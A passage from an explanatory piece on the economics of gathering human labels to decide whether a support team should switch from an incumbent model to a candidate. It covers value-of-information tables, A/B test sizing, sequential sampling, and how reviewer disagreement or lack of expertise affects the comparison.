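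The support team expects a gain of 0.9 points, with a variance of 4.9. As before, each point is worth $10,000 a year and switching costs $6,000, or 0.6 points over a year, so *g* is 0.3. If the team had to decide today, it would switch, for an expected net gain of $3,000. Suppose each new label costs $5 of an agent's time.

| New labels | Value | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,700 | $500 | $2,200 |
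| 200 | $3,800 | $1,000 | $2,800 |
| 320 | $4,600 | $1,600 | $3,000 |
| 500 | $5,300 | $2,500 | $2,800 |
| 3,700 | $7,000 | $18,500 | −$11,500 |

Collecting about 320 more labels is best. They are valuable because the decision is close, with a 42% chance that the team would keep the incumbent after all once it saw them. Perfect knowledge of the gain would be worth only $7,400, so any review of this comparison that costs more than that is not worth its cost. Waiting for the labels costs little, less than $200 of expected gain per week.

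If a newer model will replace the candidate after three months, the switching cost is 2.4 points and the team should keep the incumbent. A hundred more labels would then cost $500 but add only about $80 in value, and no other number of labels would be worth buying either. A team should therefore spend most on review when the decision is close and the candidate will be in use for a long time.

Some companies won't adopt a new model without a review, however much they expect to gain from it. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* allows for this by comparing the study with the default of not adopting. On that basis, the 320 labels would be worth $7,600 to the support company, but the company could get $3,000 of that without any labels by dropping its review requirement and switching now.

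The best number of observations can be smaller or larger than the number a significance test requires. In *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, Bader, Cossin and colleagues (2018) add patients to a planned trial until the next two patients would cost more than their information is worth. Across four trials, this gave sample sizes from about a quarter below the conventional size to about a quarter above it. The largest increase, from 1,000 to 1,233 eyes per group, was in a trial of cataract surgery whose result would affect 670,000 patients a year for ten years. Other things being equal, the best size rises with the number of people the decision affects, so a company with millions of customers could justify far more labels than the support team could.

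The same reasoning applies to live trials. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) sets the size of an A/B test by weighing what the company learns against the number of customers who get the worse version during the test. Suppose the true differences in resolution rate between models have a spread of one percentage point, switching is free, and the support company plans over a year of traffic. The formula then gives about 11,600 customers per group, which takes 47 days to reach. A conventional test designed to detect a one-point difference would take five months.

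A team can save more by buying labels in batches and repeating the calculation after each batch. In an example in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026), stopping as soon as further sampling was no longer worth its cost took about 119 samples on average, compared with 207 for the best fixed sample size. The support team could buy 50 labels at a time and stop early if either model was clearly ahead.

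These calculations count only random error. If the agents' tastes differ from customers' by about three points in an unknown direction, the 320 labels are worth about $3,700 instead of $4,600, because more labels from the same agents can't remove that difference. The calculations also cover only the average gain, so they don't replace the separate check for false promises of refunds.

### Reviewers who disagree or lack expertise

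All these methods treat human labels as the standard. Kim says that this is often a pragmatic choice, and that the design doesn't deal with unreliable reviewers. Li reports that even two experts who labelled the same 84 web-browsing attempts agreed about success or failure only 89% of the time.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. If the support agents' 81% agreement came entirely from independent slips, each agent would give the right verdict about 89% of the time. Such slips favour neither model, but they shrink a two-point lead to about 1.6 points, so the team would need about 1.6 times as many labels as with perfect reviewers. Having three agents vote on each comparison would fix most of the errors, but would take more than twice as many labels in total as using one agent. The team should usually spread its labels over more prompts instead, and have several people label only a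 small sample to measure how often they agree.

Other disagreement reflects real differences in preference. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that variation among human labels need not be noise that a team can remove. One agent may prefer brief replies and another thorough ones, and customers may be divided in the same way. In that case, the share of people who prefer the candidate is the right thing to measure, and asking the agents to reach a consensus would hide it.

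When agents' tastes really differ, the result depends partly on who does the labelling. Suppose agents differ in how often they prefer the candidate, with a spread of five points, and four agents label 50 comparisons each. These differences raise the standard error from the human labels from 3.5 points to 4.3. Doubling the number of labels from the same four agents would lower it only to 3.5, while dividing the original 200 among twenty agents would lower it to 3.7 without any extra labels.

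If the agents disagree about facts, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund, the company should clarify the instructions or ask whoever is responsible for the policy. Arawjo advises using a grader alongside people only when people would agree substantially, which usually means a kappa above 0.6. The support agents' 81% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.62, just above that threshold. Below 0.6, Arawjo recommends labelling everything by hand or using a trusted automatic measure.

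Reviewers who lack expertise are a bigger problem, because their mistakes tend to go in the same direction. Someone who doesn't know the refund rules may favour whichever reply sounds more confident, and adding more such reviewers would make the result more precise without correcting it. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. If the majority vote of such workers is less accurate than the model they assess, their labels, however many, can at most double the value of a smaller set of expert labels.

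The support company should therefore check inexpert reviewers against experts on a random sample, as it does its grader. Reviewers should also judge replies without knowing which model wrote each one or which reply the grader chose. People who see the grader's judgment sometimes defer to it, as in the study by Zheng and colleagues, which makes the grader look more accurate than it is.
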